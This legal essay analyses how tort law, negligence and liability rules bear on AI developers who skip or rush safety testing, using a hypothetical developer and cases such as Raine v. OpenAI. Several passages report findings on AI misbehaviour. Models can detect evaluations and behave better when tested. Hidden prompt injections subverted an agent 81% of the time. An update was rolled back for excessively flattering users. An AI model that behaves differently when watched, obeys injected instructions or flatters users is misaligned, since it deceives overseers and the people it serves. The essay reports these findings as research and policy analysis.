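Even if everyone agrees that the tests would have caught the flaw, Larkfield can point out that somebody else committed the crime. The victims then have to show that the attackers used Larkfield's model and needed it to commit the crime.

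If there was a one-in-four chance that the attackers would have done the same damage with a rival's model, the 60% chance that the assessment would have prevented the harm falls to 45%, and the victims lose again. A presumption about what the tests would have found does not solve this problem. Victims may also be unable to show which model the attackers used. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep logs, but Ramakrishnan points out that if attackers download the weights, victims will often struggle to prove that the attackers used that model. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore have a reason to release the weights, which is riskier.

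Larkfield can also argue that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, an argument Arnold feared courts would accept. The argument is much weaker if the law requires Larkfield to test for cyberattack misuse, because a cyberattack is then hard to call unexpected. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a criminal act does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly when the motel blamed the drownings on the father's own carelessness. The lifeguard law protected careless swimmers, among others, so his carelessness could not break the chain.

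Courts have also held people responsible for failing to guard dangerous things. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised a duty to protect anthrax from theft and criminal misuse. The case would help victims most if thieves had stolen Larkfield's weights. It is less clear that it would help if the attackers were ordinary paying customers. Courts also sometimes make exceptions to the duty of care on policy grounds.

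### Is it fair to shift the burden?

The lawyer for the owners of the *Mary Troop* objected that courts had never reduced a ship's damages for a fault that did not contribute to the collision. Larkfield could make a similar objection. In the 40% case, a rule like the one in *The Pennsylvania* would make it pay $20bn for an attack that would probably have happened even if it had obeyed the law. The standard can also be impossible to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the *Mary Troop*'s owners could not rebut the presumption, because nobody could know how far a foghorn would have carried that morning.

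The reply is that somebody has to bear the loss when causation is uncertain, and the defendant is the one who broke the rule. The justices admitted that they were speculating but said the ship's own fault had made speculation necessary. In *Haft*, the court added that the motel controlled the pool, profited from it and could easily have complied. If victims always had to prove what a missing safeguard would have achieved, defendants would benefit from having left it out.

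This reply is strong when a developer ran no tests and kept no copy of the model. It is much less persuasive when the developer skipped one test of many, or when independent experts can still run the missing tests. It is also a better reason for making Larkfield produce evidence than for making it pay for the whole disaster on the basis of a 5% chance that the tests would have prevented it.

A legislature could answer most of the objection by combining lost-chance damages with a shift in the burden of proof to the developer. Larkfield would owe the full $20bn unless it could prove how likely the assessment was to have prevented the attack, in which case it would owe only that percentage of the damages. If it proved that the chance was 40%, it would owe $8bn. It would also have a good reason to keep a copy of every model it releases.

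## How a court would judge whether an assessment was adequate

Suppose Larkfield tested its model before release, but the victims say it tested too little. A court could compare Larkfield's records with the statute if the statute listed the required tests, but assessment laws are rarely that specific. California's SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks. A law that only demanded an "adequate" assessment would leave the court to decide how much testing is enough.

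### The Hand test

American judges often start from a formula that the federal judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to keep the barge afloat. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The wartime harbour was crowded and an attendant would have cost little, so the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss.

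Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. By that measure, leaving out Larkfield's assessment is careless, because the assessment would avoid $120m of expected harm and cost $50m. A further test that cost $30m and lowered the remaining chance from 0.4% to 0.35% would avoid only $10m of expected harm. A reasonable developer would not run it, even though an attack might later exploit the gap it would have closed.

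The court has to examine each step separately. Together, the assessment and the further test cost $80m and avoid $130m of expected harm, so they look worthwhile, even though the further test costs $20m more than the harm it avoids. Judging the work only as a whole can also favour the developer. If Larkfield ran a hurried version of the assessment for $15m and avoided $60m of expected harm, that would be excellent value. But finishing the assessment would cost $35m more and avoid another $60m, so stopping early would be careless.

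The Hand test also depends on what counts as a cost. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. If waiting for the assessment would cost hospitals and other users $80m, the assessment's real cost is $130m and it fails the Hand test. Larkfield's own lost profit deserves less weight if its customers go to a rival with an equally good model. When a statute requires developers to run a particular test, the legislature has already decided that the test is worth having.

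Juries seldom hear the formula. The judge usually tells them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the lawyers then argue about risks and costs. The formula's result is also only as accurate as the estimate of P. If an attack were more than three times as likely as Larkfield believed, the $30m test would have been worth running after all.

### What other developers do, and what the law requires

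Hand also wrote the 1932 tugboat decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which a working radio would have warned the crews of a gale. He accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but held that courts must make the final decision because a whole industry can fall behind. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Industry custom may be a poor guide to adequate testing in frontier AI, where a handful of companies set the custom while racing each other. If all of them allow two weeks for testing, the reason may be that each fears falling behind. Custom is more useful to a claimant when the developer did less than its rivals. A developer that spent a week on tests for which its competitors allow three months should have to explain why. Courts largely let doctors set their own standard, but AI evaluation lacks medicine's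 licensing and long experience of what works.

Compliance with a statute is also evidence of care, but it is usually not a complete defence because statutes tend to set minimum standards. In *Edwards v. Basel Pharmaceuticals* (1997), a man died of a heart attack after smoking while he wore two nicotine patches. Oklahoma's highest court held that meeting the federal requirements for patient warnings did not necessarily make the warning adequate under state law. So a developer that followed SB 53 could still lose a negligence case. Its compliance should carry the most weight if its framework was demanding and an outsider had checked the work, and very little if the developer had promised almost nothing.

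### Product law and missing tests

Most American courts do not treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that a lack of testing cannot hurt anyone if the product is well designed, well made and properly labelled. A California appeal court took a similar view in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about silicone breast implants, and refused to recognise an independent duty to run long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have shown.

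But a manufacturer gains little by staying ignorant. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), brought by a worker who had installed asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field, including what reasonable testing would have revealed. On that approach, a court would treat Larkfield as if it knew about any flaw that reasonable tests would have found. A plaintiff could then use the missing test to support a claim that the design was defective or that Larkfield failed to give a warning.

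California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second compares the design's risks with its benefits, much as Hand did. But under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. A developer with few test results would find that difficult.

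Ramakrishnan would bring something similar into negligence law. If a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness, including proof of which test was missing. The idea fits cases where an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, but it fits less well when a criminal has worked hard to trick a model into helping, as in Larkfield's case, because even a good model may occasionally be tricked.

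### Reviewing the process

American environmental law offers one way for judges to review government decisions on subjects they do not understand well. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them, and courts ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at those effects. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court said that the act forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones.

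A court reviewing Larkfield's assessment in a similar way would look at the dangers it considered, the evidence it gathered and its response to staff who disagreed. The court would also check that the decision to release followed from the results. If the evaluators had reported that attackers could get past the safeguards and the managers had released the model without explaining why, Larkfield would fail the review, and a judge could conclude this without being able to run the tests.

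Such a review is weak because a developer can pass it by writing a lot. Courts may also be very deferential. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a lower court had faulted a 3,600-page study of an 88-mile railway in Utah for neglecting the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to give agencies substantial deference. Agencies can claim this deference because they are expert and answer to elected officials. Larkfield has the expertise but makes money from a quick release, so judges should trust it less.

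The usual remedy also differs. An environmental court can send a study back before anyone lays the track, whereas Larkfield's victims sue after the damage. Process review is therefore best suited to deciding whether Larkfield did the assessment the statute required. Even if it did, a negligence court could still find that releasing the model given those results was unreasonable.

### Standards a court could borrow

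The developer's own safety framework is the obvious starting point because lawyers can compare what the company promised with what it did, and the company can hardly call its own standard unrealistic. Before laws such as SB 53 made compliance compulsory, breaking an internal rule was normally only some evidence of carelessness, partly because courts did not want to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. A framework may also leave out the harm in question. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and was not designed to test how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager.

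The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary, but Kierans and colleagues argue that it can still carry legal weight because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. They also want NIST to strengthen it, noting that before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, Japan's nuclear governance let people overlook uncomfortable facts while formally following procedure. They would have developers document how they engaged with safety problems and why they accepted particular risks. The current framework calls for companies to measure and manage their risks, but it doesn't specify how many days of red-teaming are enough or what result should stop a release.

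The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to use state-of-the-art evaluations, to try as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and in most cases to involve independent evaluators. Signing the code helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. A claimant in an American court could use the code as evidence of what was feasible, especially against a developer that had signed it, although the code does not bind the court.

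California came close to giving courts a list of its own. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and named four considerations, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
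- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks

This list is sensible. The first two items work together, because otherwise a developer could do well by following a weak protocol. The third lets a court consider industry custom without treating it as decisive, and the fourth resembles hard look review. But the bill didn't specify weights for the items, so a court would still have had to decide how to judge a developer that had a strong protocol but rushed its investigation.

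An earlier draft of SB-1047 required "reasonable assurance" that the safety protocol would prevent critical harm. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that a failure to meet this standard would be extraordinarily hard to prove if nobody had thought of a better method. The same objection applies to reasonable care. If every known test would have missed the flaw, Larkfield took reasonable care and its victims get nothing. Weil proposed strict liability, which gives developers a reason to invent better tests as well as run the existing ones.

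### How much a test result proves

Even a developer that follows every standard can get a misleading result, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that this ability had become more common. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass and then misbehave in use. A court should therefore not rely on a clean result alone, and should ask whether the developer checked for this behaviour.

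Testers may also fail to elicit what a model can do. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent had to read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack the institute devised succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. An honest developer using the older attacks would have reported that its agent was fairly safe, and a claimant's expert could later have made the developer look reckless.

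An assessment can also become outdated when a developer changes a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within days began withdrawing the update because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that its standard tests and small trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. An assessment from the original launch could not have shown whether the update was safe. For a model that changes every few weeks, a court has to ask which version hurt the claimant and whether the changes since the last full assessment were large enough to require another.

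Evaluators can reach conclusions that seem opposed without either having made a mistake. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The first study measured knowledge, and the second measured whether beginners could apply it in the laboratory. In a lawsuit, each side would hire an expert who relied on the study that supported its case.

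A court will learn more from how a developer tested its model than from the model's score. A developer that tried hard to make its model fail, reported what it could not measure and retested after large changes has a good defence even if its assessment missed a risk.

### Experts, hindsight and records

A judge has to let these experts testify before a jury can hear them. Federal judges ask whether an expert used reliable methods, considering factors such as error rates and acceptance by other scientists. California judges also exclude opinions that rest on speculation. Many AI evaluations are too new to have known error rates, so a judge could exclude a claimant's expert who says another month of red-teaming would have found the flaw. The same standard ought to apply to a developer's expert who says it would not have. Many of the people best qualified to testify work for AI developers or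 depend on them for access to models.

Knowledge of the outcome distorts judgments about risk. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. More than three-quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who had learned that the flood happened thought the city negligent for not paying. A jury could easily make the same mistake about Larkfield's $30m test. After the attack, it would compare the $30m with $20bn of damage, although the correct comparison is between $30m and $10m. Dated records of what the developer expected, and why it stopped testing when it did, are probably the best protection.

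Once a lawsuit is under way, courts can order a company to hand over the test logs and internal messages the claimant needs, usually with limits to protect trade secrets. But the claimant first has to write a plausible complaint without them, mostly from press reports, former employees and whatever the company has published.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the best-known lawsuit about rushed AI testing, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Adam had died by suicide on April 11 that year, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents claim defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and unfair business practices. California's SB 53 was not in force when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so they have to argue that OpenAI's testing fell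 short of ordinary legal standards.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in October 2025, alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to May 13, 2024 because Google planned to present its Gemini model the next day. It alleges that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The complaint relies on "reports" for the one-week figure and quotes an unnamed employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

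The parents criticise the method as well as the speed. They infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, citing a document the company published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on such tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

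If a court accepts the 73.5% score, it may be stronger evidence than the length of the testing, because it shows that a particular, feasible test gave a worse result. But GPT-4o changed between its launch and August 2025, so the later score is an imperfect guide to what OpenAI would have found in May 2024. OpenAI may also try to exclude evidence of its improved testing, because California does not let claimants use precautions taken after an accident to prove negligence, although its courts allow such evidence in strict product liability. The score is arguably a measurement and not a precaution, so a judge might admit it in both kinds of claim.

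The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules on suicide twice. Days before the launch, the company allegedly replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to stay in them. In February 2025, it allegedly took self-harm off its list of forbidden content. The family's press notice, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes this as a change of theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The adequacy of the tests is less central under the new theory, because if OpenAI chose the behaviour that hurt Adam, the parents do not need to show that better tests would have discovered it.

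OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. NewsX's *ChatGPT Accused of Acting as a Suicide Coach in Multiple Lawsuits* reports OpenAI's position that GPT-4o had undergone extensive mental health testing. That could be true even if the final evaluation took a week. A court would need the test plans, the results and the objections from staff to know whether the two accounts conflict.

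On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request, and Adam's father opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all the cases until a trial judge was assigned. It made no finding about OpenAI's testing. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers expected four new private lawsuits to join the proceeding.

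### The other chatbot lawsuits

The allegation about the single week also appears in other cases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats it in nearly the same words, together with the quotation about the party, but the repetition is not further evidence for it. If the parties in the coordinated cases exchange evidence, OpenAI's records could confirm or refute the allegation for many claimants at once.

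Courts have so far ruled mostly on preliminary points. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, a federal judge in Florida let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The ruling treated the chatbot as a product, but OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If OpenAI wins that argument, the strict product liability claims could fail, which would give more weight to negligence and to how much testing was reasonable.

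In April 2026 another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a case against OpenAI about a man who killed his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the ruling was about the case's overlap with a state case. The ruling did not concern testing. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If a court decided that OpenAI owed no duty, it would not need to consider whether the company had tested enough.

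On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next without enough testing, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

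In a deception claim, a court would judge a developer's testing against what the developer said about its product. The issue in *Raine* is whether OpenAI tested enough to release GPT-4o with reasonable care. The states can argue that, whatever reasonable care required, OpenAI had not tested enough to justify what it told parents. That may be easier to prove, because a court can compare the public statement with the test results behind it. However, a developer can also avoid such a claim by promising less, without improving its testing.

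## Whether the threat of lawsuits discourages testing

A developer can also protect itself in court by finding out less about its model. In *Raine*, OpenAI cites its testing in its defence, but some of the parents' strongest evidence is a test score that OpenAI published. Ramakrishnan argues that any form of liability gives AI developers some reason not to investigate or disclose the dangers of their models.

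### Ramakrishnan's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. Tests and internal investigations create records of what a model can do and what harm it has done.
2. In a lawsuit, claimants can obtain those records.
3. The records may help claimants prove that the model caused their injuries.
4. They may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.
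5. A developer can cite careful testing as proof of reasonable care, but that benefit may be smaller than the added risk.
6. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also face regulators that can demand information or penalise silence. AI developers face much less of this.

A developer that cares only about profit will therefore investigate and disclose too little. Fear of bad publicity has the same effect even if nobody sues. Ramakrishnan doesn't think AI companies are purely selfish, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. The problem is worse for AI because so many leading experts work inside these companies. If a developer doesn't check whether its model can evade human control, few outsiders can check instead.

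The fifth step is the most doubtful, because it depends on how a developer would do in court if it hadn't tested. Suppose Larkfield could pay any award, and victims of an untested model had a 50% chance of winning. Skipping the assessment would cost it $100m on average. Doing the assessment would cost slightly less, $98m in total, even if the records raised the victims' chance of winning to 60%. But if victims of an untested model won only 30% of the time, skipping would cost $60m, and testing would cost more than that if the records gave victims even a one-in-seven chance of winning. The argument is therefore strongest where developers that skip assessments rarely lose in court.

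The disincentive to investigate is also stronger after release. A test before release can at least prevent an attack. But suppose Larkfield suspects that a customer used its model to break into a bank, and the bank has no idea how it happened. Searching the logs might help Larkfield block that customer, but it might also create evidence for a lawsuit that the bank could not otherwise bring.

The sixth step is less true than it was before California's SB 53. But developers write their own frameworks under that law, so they still have a lot of control over what they find out.

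### When ignorance pays

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) reached a more hopeful conclusion about some liability rules. He analysed companies that can find out how dangerous their activity is before choosing their precautions. In *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) restate his results and extend them to companies that can buy insurance.

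Under strict liability, a company that knows about a danger can choose better precautions and keep the savings. Under what Shavell called "complete" negligence, failing to investigate is itself a breach, so a company pays for all the harm unless it investigated and took suitable precautions. Under "actual information" negligence, a court asks only whether the company took suitable precautions given what it knew.

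The table applies these rules to Larkfield. It includes the $50m cost of the assessment and assumes that Larkfield can pay in full and repairs what it can, and that courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | Cost of skipping | Cost of assessing | Result of staying ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200m | $130m | Larkfield loses $70m |
| Negligence that treats failure to investigate as a breach | $200m | $50m | Larkfield loses $150m |
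| Negligence based only on what Larkfield knew | $0 | $50m | Larkfield saves $50m |

Under strict liability, the $70m that Larkfield gains by testing equals the net benefit to society. Complete negligence can encourage too much testing. Under that rule, Larkfield would pay up to $200m for an assessment that prevents $120m of harm, unless courts excused it from tests that cost more than they are worth.

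Under the actual-information rule, skipping a test doesn't always save a developer money, because a developer who doesn't know the risks may still need general safeguards. Suppose those safeguards cost $30m and the test is free. There is a one-in-four chance that the test would show the model is dangerous and needs $100m of safeguards. Otherwise, it would show that the model is fairly harmless and needs only $10m. The average cost of safeguards after testing is $32.5m, so the developer would skip the test. If a harmless model needed no safeguards, the average would fall to $25m and the developer would run the test.

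American courts usually expect companies to investigate, as in the asbestos case *Borel*, and a statute that requires an assessment makes the duty explicit. But if the assessment had only a 40% chance of preventing the attack, victims could not prove causation, and Larkfield would still save $50m by staying ignorant.

Shavell's result for strict liability seems to contradict Ramakrishnan's argument because the two rest on different assumptions. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's version of Shavell's result, courts work perfectly and an accident reveals how dangerous the activity was. A company's records can't hurt it, because the court would learn the truth anyway. In Ramakrishnan's account, victims may never find out what hurt them. Strict liability then makes evidence of causation even more damaging to the developer, because claimants no longer need to prove carelessness. Evidence that the developer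 knew of the danger could still bring punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore considers strict liability a partial solution at most, as part of a wider argument for negligence liability.

The better assumption depends on the harm. After a $20bn attack, governments and insurers would work hard to find out which model the attackers had used, so Larkfield could not count on its own ignorance to keep the cause hidden. The cause would be more likely to stay hidden if Larkfield's model gave thousands of people slightly harmful advice.

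Even under strict liability, insurance can discourage testing. Suppose a developer that hasn't tested pays $20m a year for insurance and precautions. A free test would change that cost to either $5m or $33m, with equal chances. Testing would save $1m on average, but a company that dislikes financial risk might prefer the certain $20m. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that an insurer could remove this gamble by charging everyone the same premium and refunding the cost of the extra precautions that a dangerous activity needs, provided it could check that the company had tested. The problem is probably smaller for a large developer whose shareholders also own many other companies.

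### Evidence from other industries

The evidence that companies avoid testing for fear of lawsuits is weaker than the theory. Ramakrishnan cites two 1997 law review articles, by Margaret Berger and Wendy Wagner, on toxic products. If nobody has studied whether a chemical causes a disease, victims will struggle to prove that it does, so the manufacturer may prefer not to know. This is a plausible motive, but a company may also skip studies because they are expensive.

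Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point to litigation involving the disclosure of risks from drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. Companies that hide a danger may fear losing customers as much as being sued, so these cases don't isolate the effect of liability.

Cybersecurity offers more direct evidence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. It found that lawyers directing the response to a data breach often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes to write no report at all, to keep the findings from claimants. This is good evidence that liability affects what companies write down, but it comes from interviews and concerns investigations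 after an attack, not tests before a release.

Lawsuits can also reveal dangers. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found evidence that private lawyers' investigations had helped start car recalls. Kierans and colleagues report that research with judges, lawyers and insurers found that thorough documentation of nuclear safety practices could significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They add that aviation software developers must document their work in detail, and that this has not stifled innovation.

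AI developers also seem to find their testing useful in court. In the cases Ramakrishnan found about dangerously misaligned behaviour, the developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, not that nobody could have predicted the behaviour. A company's lawyers can therefore tell managers that more testing will help if somebody sues.

None of this evidence measures how much AI developers test. The evidence that liability makes companies write down and share less is stronger than the evidence that it makes them run fewer tests.

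### Making the assessment compulsory

The most obvious way to keep the threat of lawsuits from discouraging testing is to require tests by statute. Skipping a required test is then a violation, even if the developer would rather not know the result. Claimants lose nothing and gain records they can request. Users bear some of the burden through higher prices and later releases.

However, a regulator can only require tests it has thought of. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame, but not whether its smoke was poisonous. An AI developer could likewise run every required test and avoid looking for a danger that only its own staff suspect.

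A duty to publish results can discourage these optional tests. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies decide whether to pay for information about their products' risks. Compulsory disclosure gives them less reason to do so, because they can no longer publish good results and withhold bad ones that would reduce sales. Customers learn more of what companies know, but companies know less, so either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better overall.

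The same is true under negligence, because customers bear the harm that a careful company causes. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, since customers receive compensation for any harm and don't need to worry about the risk. But the model is about customers, and most of Larkfield's victims never bought anything from the company. A published warning helps them mainly if it prompts a regulator, a customer or Larkfield to act.

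### Heavier liability for not investigating

A legislature could also increase liability when developers fail to investigate risks and incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers consider extra damages when a developer has wrongfully injured someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident or did not hire competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the company's directors and officers could be personally liable if it had not hired such experts.

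In the earlier case, victims of an untested model win only 30% of the time. Doubling damages for a developer that had skipped its assessment would raise Larkfield's average cost of skipping from $60m to $120m, again assuming that it could pay. Testing would then be cheaper unless the records gave victims more than an 87.5% chance of winning.

This remedy helps claimants if they receive the extra damages. But developers might hire evaluators who are unlikely to find anything, which would put the public at risk. Courts would therefore have to judge whether the evaluators were competent and independent. The extra damages also depend on somebody winning a lawsuit, so a developer that expects victims never to trace their injuries to its model still has a reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully solve the problem and wants independent bodies with legal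 power to check that developers are investigating.

### Keeping assessments out of court

Another option is to keep developers' test records from claimants. American states protect many hospital reviews of doctors' mistakes this way, to encourage doctors to speak frankly.

Congress has done something similar for roads. States worried that if they listed their dangerous roads to get federal repair money, injured drivers would use the lists to sue them, so Congress barred the use of such information in damages cases. *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) concerned a woman's death at an intersection in Washington State that the county had asked for federal money to improve. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the protection but ruled that it did not cover information that another agency had collected for its own purposes.

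Courts are less willing to create this kind of protection themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from before an accident. It reasoned that companies have plenty of other reasons to review safety, including avoiding lawsuits. A developer can involve its lawyers and try to claim that an assessment is confidential legal advice, but this generally protects communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts.

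A broad privilege would make it much harder for claimants to prove their cases. Suppose Larkfield's evaluators warned that attackers could get past the safeguards, and its managers released the model anyway. The victims' experts might rediscover the flaw, but without the report they would struggle to show that the managers knew about it. The privilege would therefore give the most protection to the worst conduct, which is releasing a model despite a known danger. It would do little for a developer that skipped the assessment, because that developer would have no results to hide. The public would also learn less from trials.

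A narrower privilege is easier to justify. It could cover evaluators' frank opinions and speculative warnings, but not test results, dates or the decision to release the model. Regulators could still read everything. A developer that cited its testing as a defence would lose the privilege, since otherwise it could show the jury only the good results.

### Protected reporting, as in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport near Washington, D.C. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

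The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, makes it easier to share such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

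A reporting system for AI could collect reports of failed safeguards, dangerous abilities that surprised evaluators and attacks that nearly succeeded, so that other developers could test for the same problems. California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but the exemption does not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy.

The aviation bargain would be harder to offer Larkfield. The government can waive the penalty a pilot mainly fears with little harm to anyone else, but Larkfield fears claims that belong to its victims, who would go uncompensated if those were waived. Even in aviation, the government's promise does not settle what happens in private lawsuits. Federal courts have disagreed about whether families suing over a crash can obtain the safety reports that pilots file under separate airline programmes. One in Florida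 gave the reports some protection in 1997, and one in Kentucky refused to do so in 2008.

A sensible AI scheme would therefore protect the report but not the facts behind it. Victims could not use Larkfield's report against it in court, but they could still obtain the original logs and test results. Claimants would lose little, though Larkfield would also have less reason to report. Removing developers' names from reports would harm the public more, because customers could not tell which developer had the problem. Developers can only report problems they have noticed, so the scheme would reveal little about a model that nobody had tested.

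## Harms larger than the developer can pay

Larkfield can pay at most $4bn, although most of the calculations so far have assumed that it could pay whatever a court awarded. An attack would cause $20bn of harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how such a shortfall changes a company's behaviour. A company with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes it liable for $30,000, because it loses everything either way.

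### Shavell's model

A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident causes harm L, and the company has assets A. Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

A strictly liable company that cares only about its average costs will instead minimise

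x + p(x) × min(A, L)

where min(A, L) is the smaller of A and L. If the company can pay for all the harm, the two formulas are identical and it takes the right amount of care. If it can't, it takes too little, and with few enough assets it takes none.

Larkfield's assets would cover only a fifth of the harm, so it saves 20 cents for every dollar of expected harm it prevents. It will pay for a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents more than $5 of expected harm. The assessment prevents $2.40 per dollar, so Larkfield would lose money on it even though society would gain.

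Shavell found that negligence gives a company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, whether or not the company can pay in full, because a careful company owes nothing under negligence.

### How rich Larkfield would have to be

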